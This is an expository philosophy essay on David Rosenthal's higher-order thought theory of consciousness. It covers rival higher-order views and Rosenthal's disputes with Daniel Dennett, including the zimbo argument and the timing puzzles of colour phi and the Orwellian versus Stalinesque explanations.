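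The principle needs two refinements, which Rosenthal and Weisberg set out in 2025. First, a person's awareness of his own state must seem direct to him, with no sign that it rests on inference or testimony. If a man believes a friend who tells him he is jealous, he is aware of his jealousy, but it may still not be conscious. The awareness can in fact rest on inference, as long as it seems direct. On Rosenthal's view, if a man unconsciously notices the spring in his own step and infers that he is cheerful, his cheerfulness would be conscious. Second, the person must be aware of *himself* as being in the state, because becoming aware of somebody else's jealousy does not make that jealousy conscious.

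Fred Dretske proposed a counterexample to this principle. A woman compares two patterns of spots that are identical except that one has an extra spot. She looks at every spot but notices no difference. Dretske concluded that she had a conscious experience of the extra spot without being aware of having that experience. Rosenthal and others reply that she can be aware of seeing the spot without being aware that it is what makes the patterns different. The reply seems right, and the example does not undermine the principle.

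A more serious worry is that the principle leaves out phenomenal consciousness. Rosenthal and Weisberg reply by appealing to Thomas Nagel, who made the phrase "what it is like" famous and stressed that a conscious state must be like something *for* the organism. They doubt that a state could be like anything for a person who was wholly unaware of it. On Daniel Stoljar's reading of the phrase, by contrast, a state is conscious if being in it makes its subject feel a certain way. Rosenthal and Weisberg object that unconscious anxiety can also change how a person feels. Stoljar could answer that if the anxiety makes her feel uneasy, her uneasiness is conscious even if she doesn't know what is causing it.

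People who accept the principle need not accept Rosenthal's theory. His premises show that awareness is necessary for a state to be conscious, but not that it makes the state conscious. Dennett could say that a famous content normally makes its owner aware of it, among many other effects. Rosenthal treats the principle as a description of what a theory has to explain, and asks what the awareness consists in.

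### Why the awareness is a thought

People become aware of things either by perceiving them or by thinking of them as present. Rosenthal rules out perception as the way we are aware of our own mental states, because perceiving always involves mental qualities, such as the visual quality of red or the taste of salt. Someone who is aware of seeing red finds only the red of what she sees, and no second quality belonging to her awareness of seeing it. The awareness must therefore be a thought, and the thought must assert something, because merely wondering whether one is in pain does not make one aware of a pain.

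Rosenthal finds further support in the way people talk. Someone who says "It's raining" could almost always have said "I think it's raining", and a listener may not remember which she said. The longer sentence reports a thought and, if sincere, expresses the speaker's belief that she has that thought. Rosenthal and Weisberg suggest in their 2008 survey that people switch so easily between the two sentences because they have this higher-order thought before they speak. But the ease might equally come from habit, since a speaker who had learned that the two sentences are interchangeable might not form the higher-order thought until she needed the longer one.

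The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives another argument, based on Rosenthal's work. When a mental state is unconscious, its subject has no thought about it. When she deliberately introspects, she has a conscious thought about it. Most conscious states fall between these cases, since people see and hear things consciously without reflecting on their own minds. An unconscious thought about the state fits this middle position well, but other things may fit it too, and several rival theories propose them.

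### Seeing a red apple

In *Cognitive Approaches to Phenomenal Consciousness*, Mandik explains the theory using the perception of a red apple. Suppose an experimenter flashes a picture of a red apple and immediately covers it with a mask. A woman watching sincerely says she saw nothing, but when she has to guess between an apple and a pear, she tends to choose the apple. She is in a first-order state, the perception of a red apple, but has no thought about being in that state.

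Now the experimenter leaves the picture on the screen. The woman again perceives a red apple, but this time she also has a thought that she is seeing one, which makes her perception conscious. The thought itself is not conscious, so she notices only the apple. If she then reflects on her seeing, she forms a second thought, about the first, and becomes conscious of thinking that she sees an apple. Rosenthal calls only this last case "introspection".

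This explanation is not circular, even though it says that the perception is conscious when the woman is conscious of it, because she can be conscious of something through a mental state that is not conscious. When the masked picture affects her guess, she is, in Rosenthal's sense, conscious of the apple through a perception that is not conscious. In the same way, she can be conscious of her perception through a thought that is not conscious.

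If the higher-order thought had to be conscious too, it would need another thought about it, and so on without end. Rosenthal avoids this regress by letting the series stop at an unconscious thought, so nobody can confirm the theory by looking inward. If someone looking at an apple searches her mind and finds no thought about seeing it, that is what Rosenthal would expect. He says that higher-order thoughts are theoretical posits, which scientists should accept if they explain enough.

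Real experiments rarely offer such a neat contrast. Rosenthal notes that unconscious perceptions are typically much weaker signals than conscious ones, so the woman's two perceptions probably differ in strength as well as in whether she has a thought about them. In 2006 Hakwan Lau and Richard Passingham reduced this problem by finding conditions in which people identified stimuli equally well but differed in how often they reported seeing them. The difference in reports was associated with activity in part of the prefrontal cortex, where many higher-order theorists expect to find higher-order thoughts. This fits Rosenthal's theory, though the same activity might reflect attention or the preparation of an answer.

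### Mental qualities without consciousness

A thought that one is seeing red has no colour quality of its own, so Rosenthal needs a separate account of the quality the thought is about. He thinks this quality can be present when the perception is unconscious. In *Qualities and Consciousness* (2023), he rejects the common view that mental qualities are conscious by their nature. One argument for that view is that people know about mental qualities only through consciousness. Rosenthal replies that there is also reliable third-person knowledge of them.

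That knowledge comes from testing what people can tell apart. Rosenthal (2025), in *Objective foundations for the study of mental qualities*, starts from the just noticeable difference. Two shades are just noticeably different for a person if she can tell them apart but could not if they were physically any closer. Since people's answers vary, experimenters count a pair as different if she distinguishes it on a fixed share of trials, sometimes 50% and sometimes more.

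An experimenter can begin with any shade, say the red of a particular apple, and change it gradually until the subject can just tell the new shade from the old one. The new shade is one step away. The experimenter repeats this from each new shade, varying hue, brightness and so on, until further changes produce something the subject cannot perceive. The result is a map on which every shade has a unique place. Orange is fewer steps from red than green is.

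The map initially describes only colours in the world. Rosenthal argues that a person could not tell two shades apart if both produced the same mental quality in her. Each shade she can distinguish must therefore have its own mental quality, and the pattern of these qualities must match the map. The mental quality of red is the one whose place in this pattern corresponds to red's place on the map. Rosenthal calls this approach quality-space theory. Researchers can also apply it to pitch, smell, taste and touch. The map will differ a little from person to person and even from day to day.

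Other philosophers and scientists have built similar maps by asking people how alike their experiences seem. Rosenthal avoids this because introspective judgments are less accurate than judgments about visible objects, and because an experimenter can control the colour on a screen but not the quality in someone's mind. His method does not require conscious perception. If subjects deny seeing two stimuli but respond differently to them in a forced choice, the result can still be used to build the map.

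Someone may be unable to tell the first of three colour shades from the second, or the second from the third, yet easily tell the first from the third. Rosenthal says that all very fine measurements have such irregularities and that there are standard ways to correct for them. Byrne makes a deeper objection in *Rosenthal on Mental Qualities*. He denies that there are mental qualities as Rosenthal conceives of them, and thinks Rosenthal's remaining insights lead naturally to a simple first-order theory. On a view like this, a person's ability to tell shades apart shows that her perceptions represent different colours, and there is no need for matching qualities in her mind.

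Berger and Rosenthal (2025) say in *Perception, Qualities, and Concepts* that mental qualities have a kind of representational character found nowhere else, which lets them combine with concepts when people perceive things. Rosenthal therefore does not treat qualities and representation as alternatives, which makes his view harder to distinguish from Byrne's. But he can still say that what a perception enables a person to discriminate fixes its quality, and that her higher-order thought determines how much of that quality she is conscious of. If her perception has the quality of one exact shade but she thinks only that she is seeing red, she is conscious of seeing red and not of that shade.

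### Other versions of the theory

Armstrong and later William Lycan thought that people perceive their own mental states, much as Locke had suggested. Lycan noted that people can experience many more shades of color than they have concepts for, and argued that a perception-like monitor could keep track of them all. Rosenthal replied that comparative concepts can do this too, since someone who has no name for a shade can still think of it as slightly darker than another or as having more blue in it. Peter Carruthers objected that a monitor would have to be nearly as complex as the visual system to reproduce visual experience in full detail, and that nobody had a good explanation of why it would have evolved.

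Lycan gave up the inner-perception theory in a 2014 paper with Wesley Sauret. He had once argued that to be aware of a mental state is to represent it, so a conscious state must be one that another state represents. He now thinks that attention makes people aware of their mental states, and that attention selects a state without representing it. This also threatens Rosenthal's theory, because if awareness does not require representation, one can accept the transitivity principle and reject higher-order thoughts. Rocco Gennaro, who defends higher-order theories, replies that Sauret and Lycan have not explained what this other sort of awareness is.

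Carruthers proposed that a perception is conscious if it is available to cause a higher-order thought, whether or not the thought occurs. On this view, the brain doesn't have to form a new thought about everything a person sees. In his model, perceptions enter a short-term memory store that is accessible to the system for thinking about minds. He also held that what a state represents depends partly on what other systems can do with it, so a perception of red in the store represents both red and the experience of red.

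Rosenthal and Weisberg object that being disposed to see something is not the same as seeing it, and likewise for awareness. A reader who has been ignoring her left foot can feel it as soon as somebody mentions it. She was already disposed to become aware of the feeling, but this does not show that the feeling was conscious. Carruthers's supporters can point out that people count as knowing many things they have never considered, such as that wild zebras don't wear overcoats. That is a reasonable use of "know", but it is hard to believe that a pain hurts just because someone is disposed to become aware of it. Carruthers has since abandoned higher-order theories and now defends a first-order one, although he still prefers his old theory to Rosenthal's.

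Uriah Kriegel and Gennaro think that the awareness is part of the conscious state itself, not a separate state. On Kriegel's view, a conscious perception of an apple also represents itself, so people always have a faint awareness of their own experience at the edge of their attention. Gennaro doubts that people have this awareness when they are absorbed in a film or in putting together a bookcase. He instead treats the perception and an unconscious thought about it as parts of one complex state.

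Rosenthal's main argument against such views concerns states other than perceptions. A man who consciously doubts that it will rain does not doubt that he is doubting. Rosenthal thinks a single state cannot be both a doubt and an assertion, so the doubt and the awareness of it must be two states. Gennaro could reply that a complex state may have parts with different attitudes. In his 2026 survey, Rosenthal says that even if the awareness and the perception belong to one state, it is unclear what difference this makes, since a theorist still has to distinguish the two parts. This seems fair, at least until someone shows that combining them has effects the two would not have separately.

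Richard Brown's version differs from Rosenthal's on which state has the feeling. When the woman consciously sees the apple, Rosenthal says her perception is the conscious state, although her higher-order thought determines how seeing the apple seems to her. Brown thinks that if the thought determines this, having the higher-order representation is itself the experience. His proposal is tempting because Rosenthal allows that a higher-order thought can be enough for an experience even when the state it describes does not exist. Rosenthal replied in 2022 that Brown confuses a conscious state with a condition for there being one, and that there is rarely anything it is like to be in a higher-order state.

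Lau's version, perceptual reality monitoring, starts from the brain's need to distinguish between sources of activity in its visual areas. The activity can come from an apple on the table, from imagining an apple, or from random noise. Lau proposes that a monitoring mechanism, probably in the prefrontal cortex, estimates which of these is the source. A person consciously sees the apple when the mechanism treats the activity as a reliable sign of what is there now. The mechanism only needs to point to the activity and classify it, without describing the apple again. Closer to Truth's *Higher-Order* lists this among the higher-order theories, but it is quite different from Rosenthal's, since classifying a signal as reliable is not obviously the same as being aware of oneself as seeing something.

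Rosenthal has also questioned Lau's suggestion that the brain implements higher-order awareness in something like an inner sense. He says consciousness is a psychological phenomenon and needs a psychological explanation. But telling perception from imagination is a psychological task, whatever part of the brain performs it, so this is a weak objection to reality monitoring.

### Does the theory demand too much thinking?

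Someone looking down on a city from a high window seems to see hundreds of things at once, such as trees, roofs, moving cars and people. Carruthers argued that, on Rosenthal's theory, this person would need either a huge number of higher-order thoughts or a few enormously complicated ones. Brain tissue uses a lot of energy, and it is not clear why so much of it would have evolved to describe information that the visual system already has.

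Rosenthal and Weisberg reply that she is probably conscious of much less than she supposes. Dennett's playing card demonstration shows that people overestimate how much they can make out away from the centre of vision. They can also take in many things as a group. A person may be aware of a dense grove of trees at the edge of her view without being aware of the colour or shape of any one tree, and a single thought could cover the whole grove. This reply works well for the edges of the view but is less convincing when someone studies the colours and brushwork of a Van Gogh, because the details she is attending to are very rich. But nobody knows how much of the brain a thought takes up, so Carruthers cannot show that she would run out of room.

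The objection can also concern how sophisticated the thoughts must be. It seems odd that a person who simply sees an apple must be thinking about her own mind. Rosenthal often replies that the thoughts are almost never conscious. That explains why people don't notice them, but an unconscious thought is no simpler, since it requires the same concepts as a conscious one.

His better reply is that higher-order thoughts need very little content. A few comparative concepts, such as *lighter* and *darker*, can describe a great many shades. Higher-order thoughts also do not have to evaluate anything, whereas metacognition, as psychologists use the term, includes judging how well one knows or remembers something. To make her perception conscious, the woman only has to think that she is seeing something red. She does not need a theory of seeing, and she does not have to ask whether her eyes are working.

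The thought can only be so simple, because it must still be about a mental state. Gennaro once suggested that a creature without the concept of experience could think "this is different from that" about its experiences of red and green. The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that he must explain why this thought is about two experiences and not two coloured things. Gennaro later proposed a simple concept of seeing, but this faces a similar difficulty. One can think that somebody sees an apple and mean only that her eyes are pointing at it, which is not a thought about her mind. A concept of seeing as a mental state requires more understanding, and Rosenthal has not said exactly what is the least a person must understand about seeing to have one.

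## Dennett and Rosenthal on each other's theories

Dennett never accepted that consciousness requires thoughts about one's own mind, but he and Rosenthal agreed with each other more than either did with most of their critics. Mandik groups their theories as "cognitive approaches". Suppose a man thinks that the banana in his lunchbox is yellow, and then opens the box and sees it. Many philosophers would say that seeing the banana involves a sensation that no account of thinking could explain. Dennett and Rosenthal believe that thoughts and judgments are enough to explain why there is something it is like for him to see it. Rosenthal does believe in mental qualities, but he thinks they can occur unconsciously and that only a thought makes them conscious.

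The two also agree about evidence. Dennett began with what an outside observer can find out. Rosenthal called this wise in *Seeming to Seem* (2018), because someone who begins with first-person access cannot account for what we know about other people's minds. Both treat sincere reports as the best evidence of consciousness. Dennett's first-person operationalism ties being conscious of a stimulus to believing that one is conscious of it. Rosenthal thinks Dennett thereby accepted the main claim of the higher-order theory, and he calls that theory a "close cousin" of Dennett's.

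But the belief in Dennett's rule is not quite a higher-order thought. For Rosenthal, a higher-order thought is a particular event that begins at a certain time and that scientists might one day detect. Dennett uses "belief" in the thin sense of the intentional stance. When he says a woman believes she sees an apple, he is interpreting what she says and does as a whole, and there may be no single event in her head that is the belief. Much of their disagreement depends on whether consciousness requires such an event.

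### The zimbo

In *Consciousness Explained*, Dennett borrowed Rosenthal's theory to attack the idea of a zombie. A being that behaves exactly like a person must be able to talk about its own mind, which is easy to overlook when imagining a zombie as blank inside. Dennett therefore invented the zimbo, a zombie that has beliefs about its other beliefs and internal states. In *The Unimagined Preposterousness of Zombies* (1995), he called this a "strategic move" and said that some zombies do have an "inner life". He added that if conscious people were likely to develop words for mental states, zombies who behaved just like them must be equally likely to do so.

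Mandik explains the argument with a woman who stubs her toe on a red sofa. She thinks that she is seeing something red and is in intense pain. Her zimbo counterpart has all the same thoughts about itself. On Rosenthal's theory, a being with such a thought is in a conscious state. But a zimbo is a zombie, and by definition has no conscious states. If the theory is true, zimbos are impossible, and so is any zombie that functions exactly as a person does, because it would have the same thoughts about itself.

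Someone who believes in zombies can reject Rosenthal's theory. She can say that pain is a feeling, and that the zimbo is wrong when it thinks it has one. Mandik accepts that the idea of a zimbo is not contradictory by itself. The believer in zombies might also say that a higher-order thought needs a real pain to be about. Mandik therefore relies on a reading that Rosenthal accepts, in which the thought is enough even if the state it describes does not exist. But Rosenthal may not need this reading here, because he identifies mental qualities by what a creature can tell apart, and the zimbo can tell apart everything the woman can.

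The argument makes it harder to defend the view that feeling is more than thinking, though it will not persuade anyone who is already sure of that view. The zimbo is convinced that it is conscious and, if asked how it knows, will say that it can feel the pain in its toe. A believer in zombies says the same about herself, so she has to explain why her conviction is good evidence when the zimbo's equally firm conviction is false.

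Dennett used the higher-order theory to argue against zombies, then argued against the theory too. Mandik compares this to kicking away a ladder after climbing it. Without the theory, Dennett needed another reason to think that the zimbo is conscious. He could say that the contents in its brain influence its speech, memory and planning in the same way as the contents in the woman's brain influence hers. But that reason comes from his own theory of fame in the brain, which believers in zombies also reject.

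### Too many levels, and the Theater again

One of Dennett's complaints was that Rosenthal's theory includes more mental states than there could be evidence for. According to Rosenthal, a man who thinks it is raining may also have a separate thought that he thinks so, and when he introspects he has a third thought about the second. Dennett denied that a speaker who says "I think that I think it's raining" instead of "I think it's raining" must already have had an extra thought for the longer sentence to express.

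This complaint is reasonable about the higher levels. It is hard to say what a man would do differently if he thought that he thought that he thought it was raining, apart from telling us so. There is better evidence of a difference at the lower levels. A blindsight patient registers a line and sincerely denies seeing it, and people sometimes firmly deny thoughts or desires that explain their behaviour. Dennett could say that these contents influence some processes but not the ones that control speech. But his own method also requires him to record what the patient believes about his own seeing, and such a belief is higher-order.

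Dennett also worried that higher-order theory brings back the Cartesian Theater. If a perception stays unconscious until a thought about it occurs, the thought can seem like a spectator who has to notice it. Rosenthal answers that each conscious state has its own higher-order thought, so there is no single place where someone observes them all. When a woman sees an apple and hears a kettle, her thought about seeing and her thought about hearing could occur in different parts of her brain.

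This is a good answer to the worry about place, and would be even if all higher-order thoughts occurred in the prefrontal cortex. Perceptions would not have to travel there to become conscious, and many would affect behaviour without any higher-order thought. A higher-order thought is also far simpler than a person and is not usually conscious, so it is not a little person watching a show.

But Mandik points out that in attacking the Theater, Dennett denied that there is a specific moment when a state becomes conscious, as well as a specific place. Rosenthal thinks there is such a moment, when the higher-order thought occurs. He considers this an advantage, because it could in principle settle questions about timing that Dennett thought had no answer. The charge of bringing back the Theater therefore fails, but Dennett and Rosenthal still disagree about whether there is a definite line between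 unconscious and conscious states.

### Two kinds of awareness

Dennett had once drawn a distinction of this sort himself, between "awareness1" and "awareness2" in *Content and Consciousness*. A person has awareness1 of contents that reach a speech centre in the brain, so only creatures with language have it. Awareness2 is picking up information and responding to it appropriately. In *Get Real*, Dennett says anteaters, ants and doors with electric eyes have awareness2 just as much as people do.

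Rosenthal made a similar distinction between levels of seeming. Suppose a driver swerves to avoid a truck but sincerely says afterwards that she saw no truck. In one sense a truck seemed to be there, because she steered around it, but it did not seem so from her point of view. Dennett agreed that this distinction was "real enough" and said it descended from his own. In his old terms, she had awareness2 of the truck without awareness1.

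By then he had abandoned those terms. He now found the speech centre "all too Cartesian", because a content became conscious by arriving there. He had also come to think that seeming is more like a continuum than a set of sharp levels. His main evidence for this was Marcel's experiment, in which people's several responses to the same stimulus could conflict.

Rosenthal could try to explain such conflicts by saying that some responses express a thought about what the person sees, while an unconscious perception is enough to cause the others. But the responses in the experiment were supposed to be redundant. If a subject has agreed to blink and to say "yes" whenever she sees a light, her blink is as much a report as her "yes". If she blinks but says "no", Rosenthal has to explain why one report expresses her awareness and the other does not. Perhaps blinking became automatic after many trials.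 Until someone tests that, the experiment is a problem for any sharp division but does not establish a continuum.

Dennett's continuum is also hard to reconcile with his rule that a stimulus the subject cannot report is not part of her consciousness. He called this rule "brutally incisive" in the same reply in which he criticised Rosenthal for wanting a sharp divide. Dennett (2001) later said that the competition among contents has important thresholds, beyond which very different things happen, and that these best explain why people distinguish conscious from unconscious events. A continuum can have thresholds, as when water warms gradually and then boils. But if Dennett accepts them, he and Rosenthal disagree less about whether there is a divide than about whether a content that crosses it gains much greater influence, as Dennett would say, or a thought about it, as Rosenthal would.

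### Is an effect only evidence?

Rosenthal's main objection is that the effects Dennett appeals to are only evidence of consciousness. One of these effects is a sincere report, which expresses a thought with the same content as the report. If someone sincerely says "I see an apple", she expresses the thought that she sees an apple, and on Rosenthal's view this thought makes her seeing conscious. Her report is therefore normally enough to show that her seeing is conscious. But she could have the thought without saying anything, so a state can be conscious without being reported.

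He also relies on his claim that conscious states mostly pass without affecting behaviour or memory. He thinks first-person access makes this plain, but it is less plain than he suggests, because nobody can look back and count the states that left no memory. A content can also be famous in the brain without affecting outward behaviour, as long as it influences other processes there. The objection works better against Dennett's stricter statement in 1991 that consciousness has no reality apart from effects on later action and memory. On that view, a man who glimpses a bird, forgets it at once and never acts on the glimpse was not conscious of the bird, which is hard to believe.

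Dennett and Rosenthal argued about a case from the children's game Hide the Thimble, in which one player "hides" a thimble in plain sight and the others look for it. Betsy is facing the thimble with her eyes open, but she has not noticed it and says she does not see it. Dennett thought that, until she notices it, there is no important difference between the thimble and a child smirking behind her back. This claim seems too strong, since an object in front of her eyes can affect her later choices even if she never notices it, as a masked word can.

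Rosenthal argued that Betsy could have had a conscious sensation of the thimble for an instant. He conceded that such a sensation might seem conscious only in a technical sense, far from the word's ordinary meaning. But he pointed out that theories often let us distinguish things we otherwise couldn't. He also thought people are familiar with fleeting sights and sounds at the edge of their attention. For one of these to be conscious, he said, the person need only be aware of it for a moment, "too briefly to register as part of the subject's first-person point of view".

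Dennett doubted that such fleeting sensations exist. People believe in them partly because they think they would notice if the sensations were missing. Yet in experiments by Grimes and by Rensink and colleagues, people failed to notice large changes made to a picture during an eye movement or a flicker. People with Anton's syndrome do not notice that they are blind. Dennett is right that failing to notice an absence is poor evidence that something is present. But these findings do not show that there are no fleeting sensations, because a viewer might consciously see both versions of a picture and fail to compare them.

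Dennett also asked why a momentary event should count as consciousness of anything if it does not affect the person's point of view. The thimble's image falls on Betsy's retinas and briefly changes her visual cortex, and he saw no reason to treat Rosenthal's momentary event differently. This is unfair to Rosenthal, who requires Betsy to have a thought that she is seeing a thimble, and nothing that happens on a retina is such a thought. But Rosenthal invited the question by saying that the event would not register in her point of view. On his own theory, if Betsy has this thought, it seems to her that she sees a thimble. So he should have said that the thimble entered her point of view and was gone before she could remember it or do anything about it.

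Dennett mainly replied by again comparing consciousness to fame. He argued that nobody can have been famous without having had any effects, except in some technical sense, such as having once been inducted into a Hall of Fame. He thought it just as contradictory to say that a sensation was conscious but made no difference to anything.

Dennett blamed this mistake on flow charts of the mind. Suppose a theorist draws a box called "consciousness" and defines it by what its contents do, which is to reach speech, memory and planning. It then makes no sense to say that a content entered the box but reached none of these. In Dennett's view, the box is not a part of the brain that someone could find without knowing what its contents do.

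This is a good warning for theorists who define consciousness by its effects, but Rosenthal does not define it that way. He thinks a state is conscious because of a thought about it. The idea of a thought with no effects is not contradictory, unlike the idea of fame with no effects.

Dennett held that the content of a state depends on what the state does, so he could still ask what makes a brain event a thought about seeing a thimble if the event does nothing. But a brief event in Betsy's brain might be such a thought because events of that type usually lead people to say that they see a thimble. Similarly, a note that burns before anyone reads it still had a meaning, because its author wrote it in a language that other people use.

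Rosenthal therefore has the better argument about whether a conscious state could have no effects, but he has not shown that any such states exist. To show this, scientists would have to learn to recognise higher-order thoughts in the brains of people who report what they see, and then look for one in Betsy's brain. Dennett could hardly dismiss such a test in principle, since he had said that a well-confirmed theory might one day show that people in masking experiments saw a word and forgot it.

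In a note to *Get Real*, Dennett also asks what evidence supports Rosenthal's claim that someone might not consciously see an object but later recall exactly where it was and how it looked. He wonders how Rosenthal would distinguish this from blindsight far better than any on record. The person might also have seen the object consciously for a moment and then forgotten doing so. Until scientists can detect higher-order thoughts without relying on reports, Rosenthal has no good way to tell which of these happened.

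### Are unconscious states mental?

Rosenthal also objects to Dennett's claim that unconscious contents are only drafts and do not count as mental states. A blindsight patient, for example, may correctly guess that a line is vertical. Philosophers such as Phillips, who doubt that perception is ever unconscious, would say that if the patient really perceives the line, he does so consciously. Dennett would say that an event in the patient's brain carries information about the line but is not a mental state. Rosenthal says that the patient perceives the line unconsciously. Rosenthal finds it striking that Dennett and Phillips, for very different reasons, both deny that there are unconscious mental states.

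Rosenthal argues that this denial conflicts with the intentional stance. Suppose a man is always finding excuses to avoid a colleague, but sincerely denies disliking her. An observer might reasonably conclude from his behaviour that he dislikes her. The intentional stance, Dennett's method for ascribing beliefs and desires to people, does not require them to believe that they have those states. The man's dislike may also guide what he does for years, so it is not merely a draft that has yet to have effects.

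Dennett responded to *Seeming to Seem* in the same 2018 volume. According to Rosenthal, Dennett acknowledged that the intentional stance undermines his denial that unconscious states are mental. This did not require him to give up first-person operationalism, which Rosenthal takes to deny that people have any ordinary mental states they do not believe they are in. But Dennett's wording denies only that people can be *conscious* of a stimulus without believing that they are, which leaves room for unconscious beliefs and desires. In 1994 he had already accepted that there are "unconscious seemings", such as the driver's response to the truck.

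The concession creates more difficulty for Dennett's comparison of consciousness to fame. The man's dislike is unconscious, yet it may have influenced his life more than almost anything he consciously saw that week. So great influence is not enough to make a mental state conscious, and Dennett has to say what sort of influence is required. The obvious answer, influence on what the man believes and says about his own mind, is very close to Rosenthal's theory.

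Rosenthal proposes adding higher-order thoughts to the intentional stance because he thinks an interpreter using the stance alone cannot detect a person's awareness of his own states. He underestimates how much an interpreter can learn from what people say. If the man eventually says, "I suppose I do dislike her," an interpreter can ascribe to him both the dislike and a belief that he has it. Dennett could agree that the dislike is now conscious and that the belief is part of what makes it so, but he would still deny that there must have been an exact moment when it became conscious.

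## Is there a fact about when an experience becomes conscious?

Dennett's main argument against an exact moment when an experience becomes conscious comes from "Time and the Observer", a 1992 paper he wrote with the neurologist Marcel Kinsbourne. The paper begins with illusions in which a later event seems to change what a person experienced earlier.

### The spot that changes colour

If two small lights a short distance apart flash one after the other, people see a single light moving. Psychologists call this effect phi. The philosopher Nelson Goodman asked the psychologist Paul Kolers what would happen if the lights had different colours. Kolers and Michael von Grünau reported in 1976 that people saw one spot that set off in its original colour and abruptly changed to the other about halfway along.

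According to *Consciousness Explained*, each light was on for 150 milliseconds, with 50 milliseconds of darkness between them. If the red light comes first, the green light does not come on until 200 milliseconds after the start. Yet people say that the spot turned green halfway to the place where the green light flashed. They could use a pointer to show where the colour changed. They report this on the first trial, so they have not learned to expect green.

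The brain cannot register green before green light reaches the eye, so it must produce the change of colour afterwards, although people seem to have seen the change earlier.

Dennett and Kinsbourne describe a similar illusion of touch, the "cutaneous rabbit". A device taps a person's arm five times at the wrist, twice near the elbow and three times on the upper arm, with 50 to 200 milliseconds between taps. People feel evenly spaced hops, as if a small animal were moving up the arm, and the second tap already feels as if it is past the wrist. But if the device stops after the wrist taps, people feel all five at the wrist. The later taps therefore affect where people say they felt the earlier ones.

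### Orwellian and Stalinesque explanations

Over longer periods, a false memory is clearly different from a false experience. Suppose a man remembers a woman in a hat at Sunday's party, although no such woman was there. If a surgeon put this memory into his brain on Monday, he did not experience her on Sunday. Dennett and Kinsbourne call such a revision Orwellian, after the ministry in George Orwell's *1984* that rewrites history. If he instead hallucinated the woman at the party and remembered the hallucination accurately, they would call the case Stalinesque, after the show trials in which officials staged false confessions.

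Either explanation could apply to colour phi:

- On the Stalinesque explanation, the red spot does not become conscious until the brain has registered the green one and added the movement and the change of colour. The subject's experience is an illusion, but she remembers it correctly.
- On the Orwellian explanation, the subject is conscious of a stationary red spot and then of a stationary green one. A fraction of a second later, her brain replaces the memory of these experiences with a memory of one moving spot. She never experienced the movement that she sincerely reports.

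Reaction times might seem to favour the Orwellian explanation, but a Stalinesque theorist can account for them too. On the Stalinesque explanation, the red spot cannot become conscious until the brain has registered the green one, so people become conscious of it at least 200 milliseconds late. But Dennett and Kinsbourne expect that people told to press a button as soon as they experience a red spot would respond about equally fast whether or not a green one followed. Deliberate responses also happen almost as quickly as nerves and muscles allow, which leaves little room for a 200-millisecond delay. An Orwellian would conclude that the subject was already conscious of the red spot when she began to press. A Stalinesque theorist can reply that her brain detected the spot and started the press before she was conscious of it.

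A real dispute reached the same deadlock. The neurophysiologist Benjamin Libet claimed that it takes up to about 500 milliseconds of brain activity for a person to feel a pulse on the skin. Patricia Churchland asked nine people to say "go" as soon as they were conscious of such a pulse, and they took 358 milliseconds on average. She allowed for the time it takes to produce a word and concluded that they must have felt the pulse within about 200 milliseconds. Libet answered that people can start to speak before they are conscious of what they are responding to. Churchland's result shows how soon the brain can use information about the pulse, but it doesn't show whether the person is conscious of the pulse by then, which is what she and Libet disagreed about.

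### The argument that there is no fact

Dennett and Kinsbourne concluded that neither explanation is correct. Their argument, which they restated more clearly in a reply to commentators, has six steps:

1. The Orwellian and the Stalinesque theorist agree about which contents the brain forms, when it forms them, what the subject says and does, and how it all seems to her.
2. They disagree only about whether the brain revises the content before or after it becomes conscious.
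3. One of them can be right only if the moment when the content becomes conscious is at least as definite as the moment when the brain revises it.
4. Nothing makes a content conscious except how it combines with other contents and how it affects memory, speech and other behaviour.
5. These things happen at different times in different parts of the brain, and none of them gives a reason to single out one moment as the moment of becoming conscious.
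6. Therefore, at this scale, there is no such moment, and no fact makes one theorist right and the other wrong.

The argument depends most on step 4. Without it, Dennett and Kinsbourne would have shown only that nobody can find out which explanation is correct. Several commentators accused them of verificationism, the view that a question has no answer if nobody could ever check it. Dennett and Kinsbourne replied that experiences are real events with real dates, but that some questions about them require more precision than the events have.

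Dennett and Kinsbourne compared asking when an experience becomes conscious to asking when the British Empire learned of the truce in the War of 1812. Diplomats signed it in Belgium on 24 December 1814, but the news had not reached New Orleans when British troops fought there on 8 January. A historian could find out when each official heard. But the Empire consisted only of its officials and institutions, so we can say only that it learned of the truce sometime between 24 December and the middle of January. If a person likewise consists only of the processes in her nervous system, there may be no exact time at which *she* became aware of the red spot.

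The comparison makes the conclusion easier to believe only for someone who already accepts step 4, which is close to a statement of Dennett's theory of consciousness. Block rejected step 4 in his commentary. He suggested that only some of the brain's representations might be phenomenally conscious, perhaps because the conscious ones belong to a single system whose parts are spread around the brain. If so, there could be a fact about when a representation of the red spot entered this system. Dennett and Kinsbourne asked how anyone would identify the system without relying on subjects' reports, which fit both explanations. This is a good question about evidence, but even if Block could not answer it, that would not show that step 4 is true.

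Someone could also accept step 4 and deny step 5. Workspace theorists could choose the moment when activity suddenly spreads across the brain, and this choice would not be arbitrary because so much changes then. Dennett and Kinsbourne considered a similar proposal, that a content becomes conscious when it joins the temporarily dominant activity in the cortex. They saw no principled way to decide how long it must take part or how dominant the activity must be. But if crossing one of the thresholds that Dennett later accepted produces most of the effects of consciousness at once, he has much less reason to call that moment arbitrary.

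### What the brain does instead

On Dennett and Kinsbourne's own view, the brain works out that there was a red spot, a green spot and movement, and then concludes that the red spot moved and turned green. It does not have to produce images of the movement for an inner viewer. Because it reaches this conclusion quickly, competing contents cannot influence the subject's report. When the gap between the flashes is slightly longer, people say that they saw a red spot, then a green one, and only afterwards had the sense that the spot must have moved. Dennett and Kinsbourne treat this difference in what people notice as a real difference in experience. At the shorter interval people notice no such sequence, so on this view there is no further question about whether they were briefly conscious of a stationary red spot.

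Dennett and Kinsbourne explain metacontrast, a kind of masking, in the same way. An experimenter flashes a disc and then a ring that closely surrounds where the disc was, and people report only the ring. On their account, the brain first registers something with a circular edge, then gets good evidence of a ring and drops the disc for lack of support. This account is incomplete, because in many such experiments people see the disc quite well if the ring appears at almost the same time, and lose it when the ring comes some tens of milliseconds later. It isn't clear why the brain should have better evidence of a disc at the shorter interval. But a better explanation could still leave open whether people were conscious of the disc before they lost it.

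### Does a higher-order thought settle the order?

Rosenthal rejects step 4, since he does not think effects make a content conscious. In 2025 he wrote that his theory provides a way to resolve the timing puzzles, because scientists could in principle find out whether the brain revises a content before or after the higher-order thought begins. If a subject in the colour phi experiment first thinks that she is seeing a stationary red spot, and then that she is seeing a moving one, the Orwellian explanation is right. If she has no such thought until her brain has worked out the movement, the Stalinesque explanation is right.

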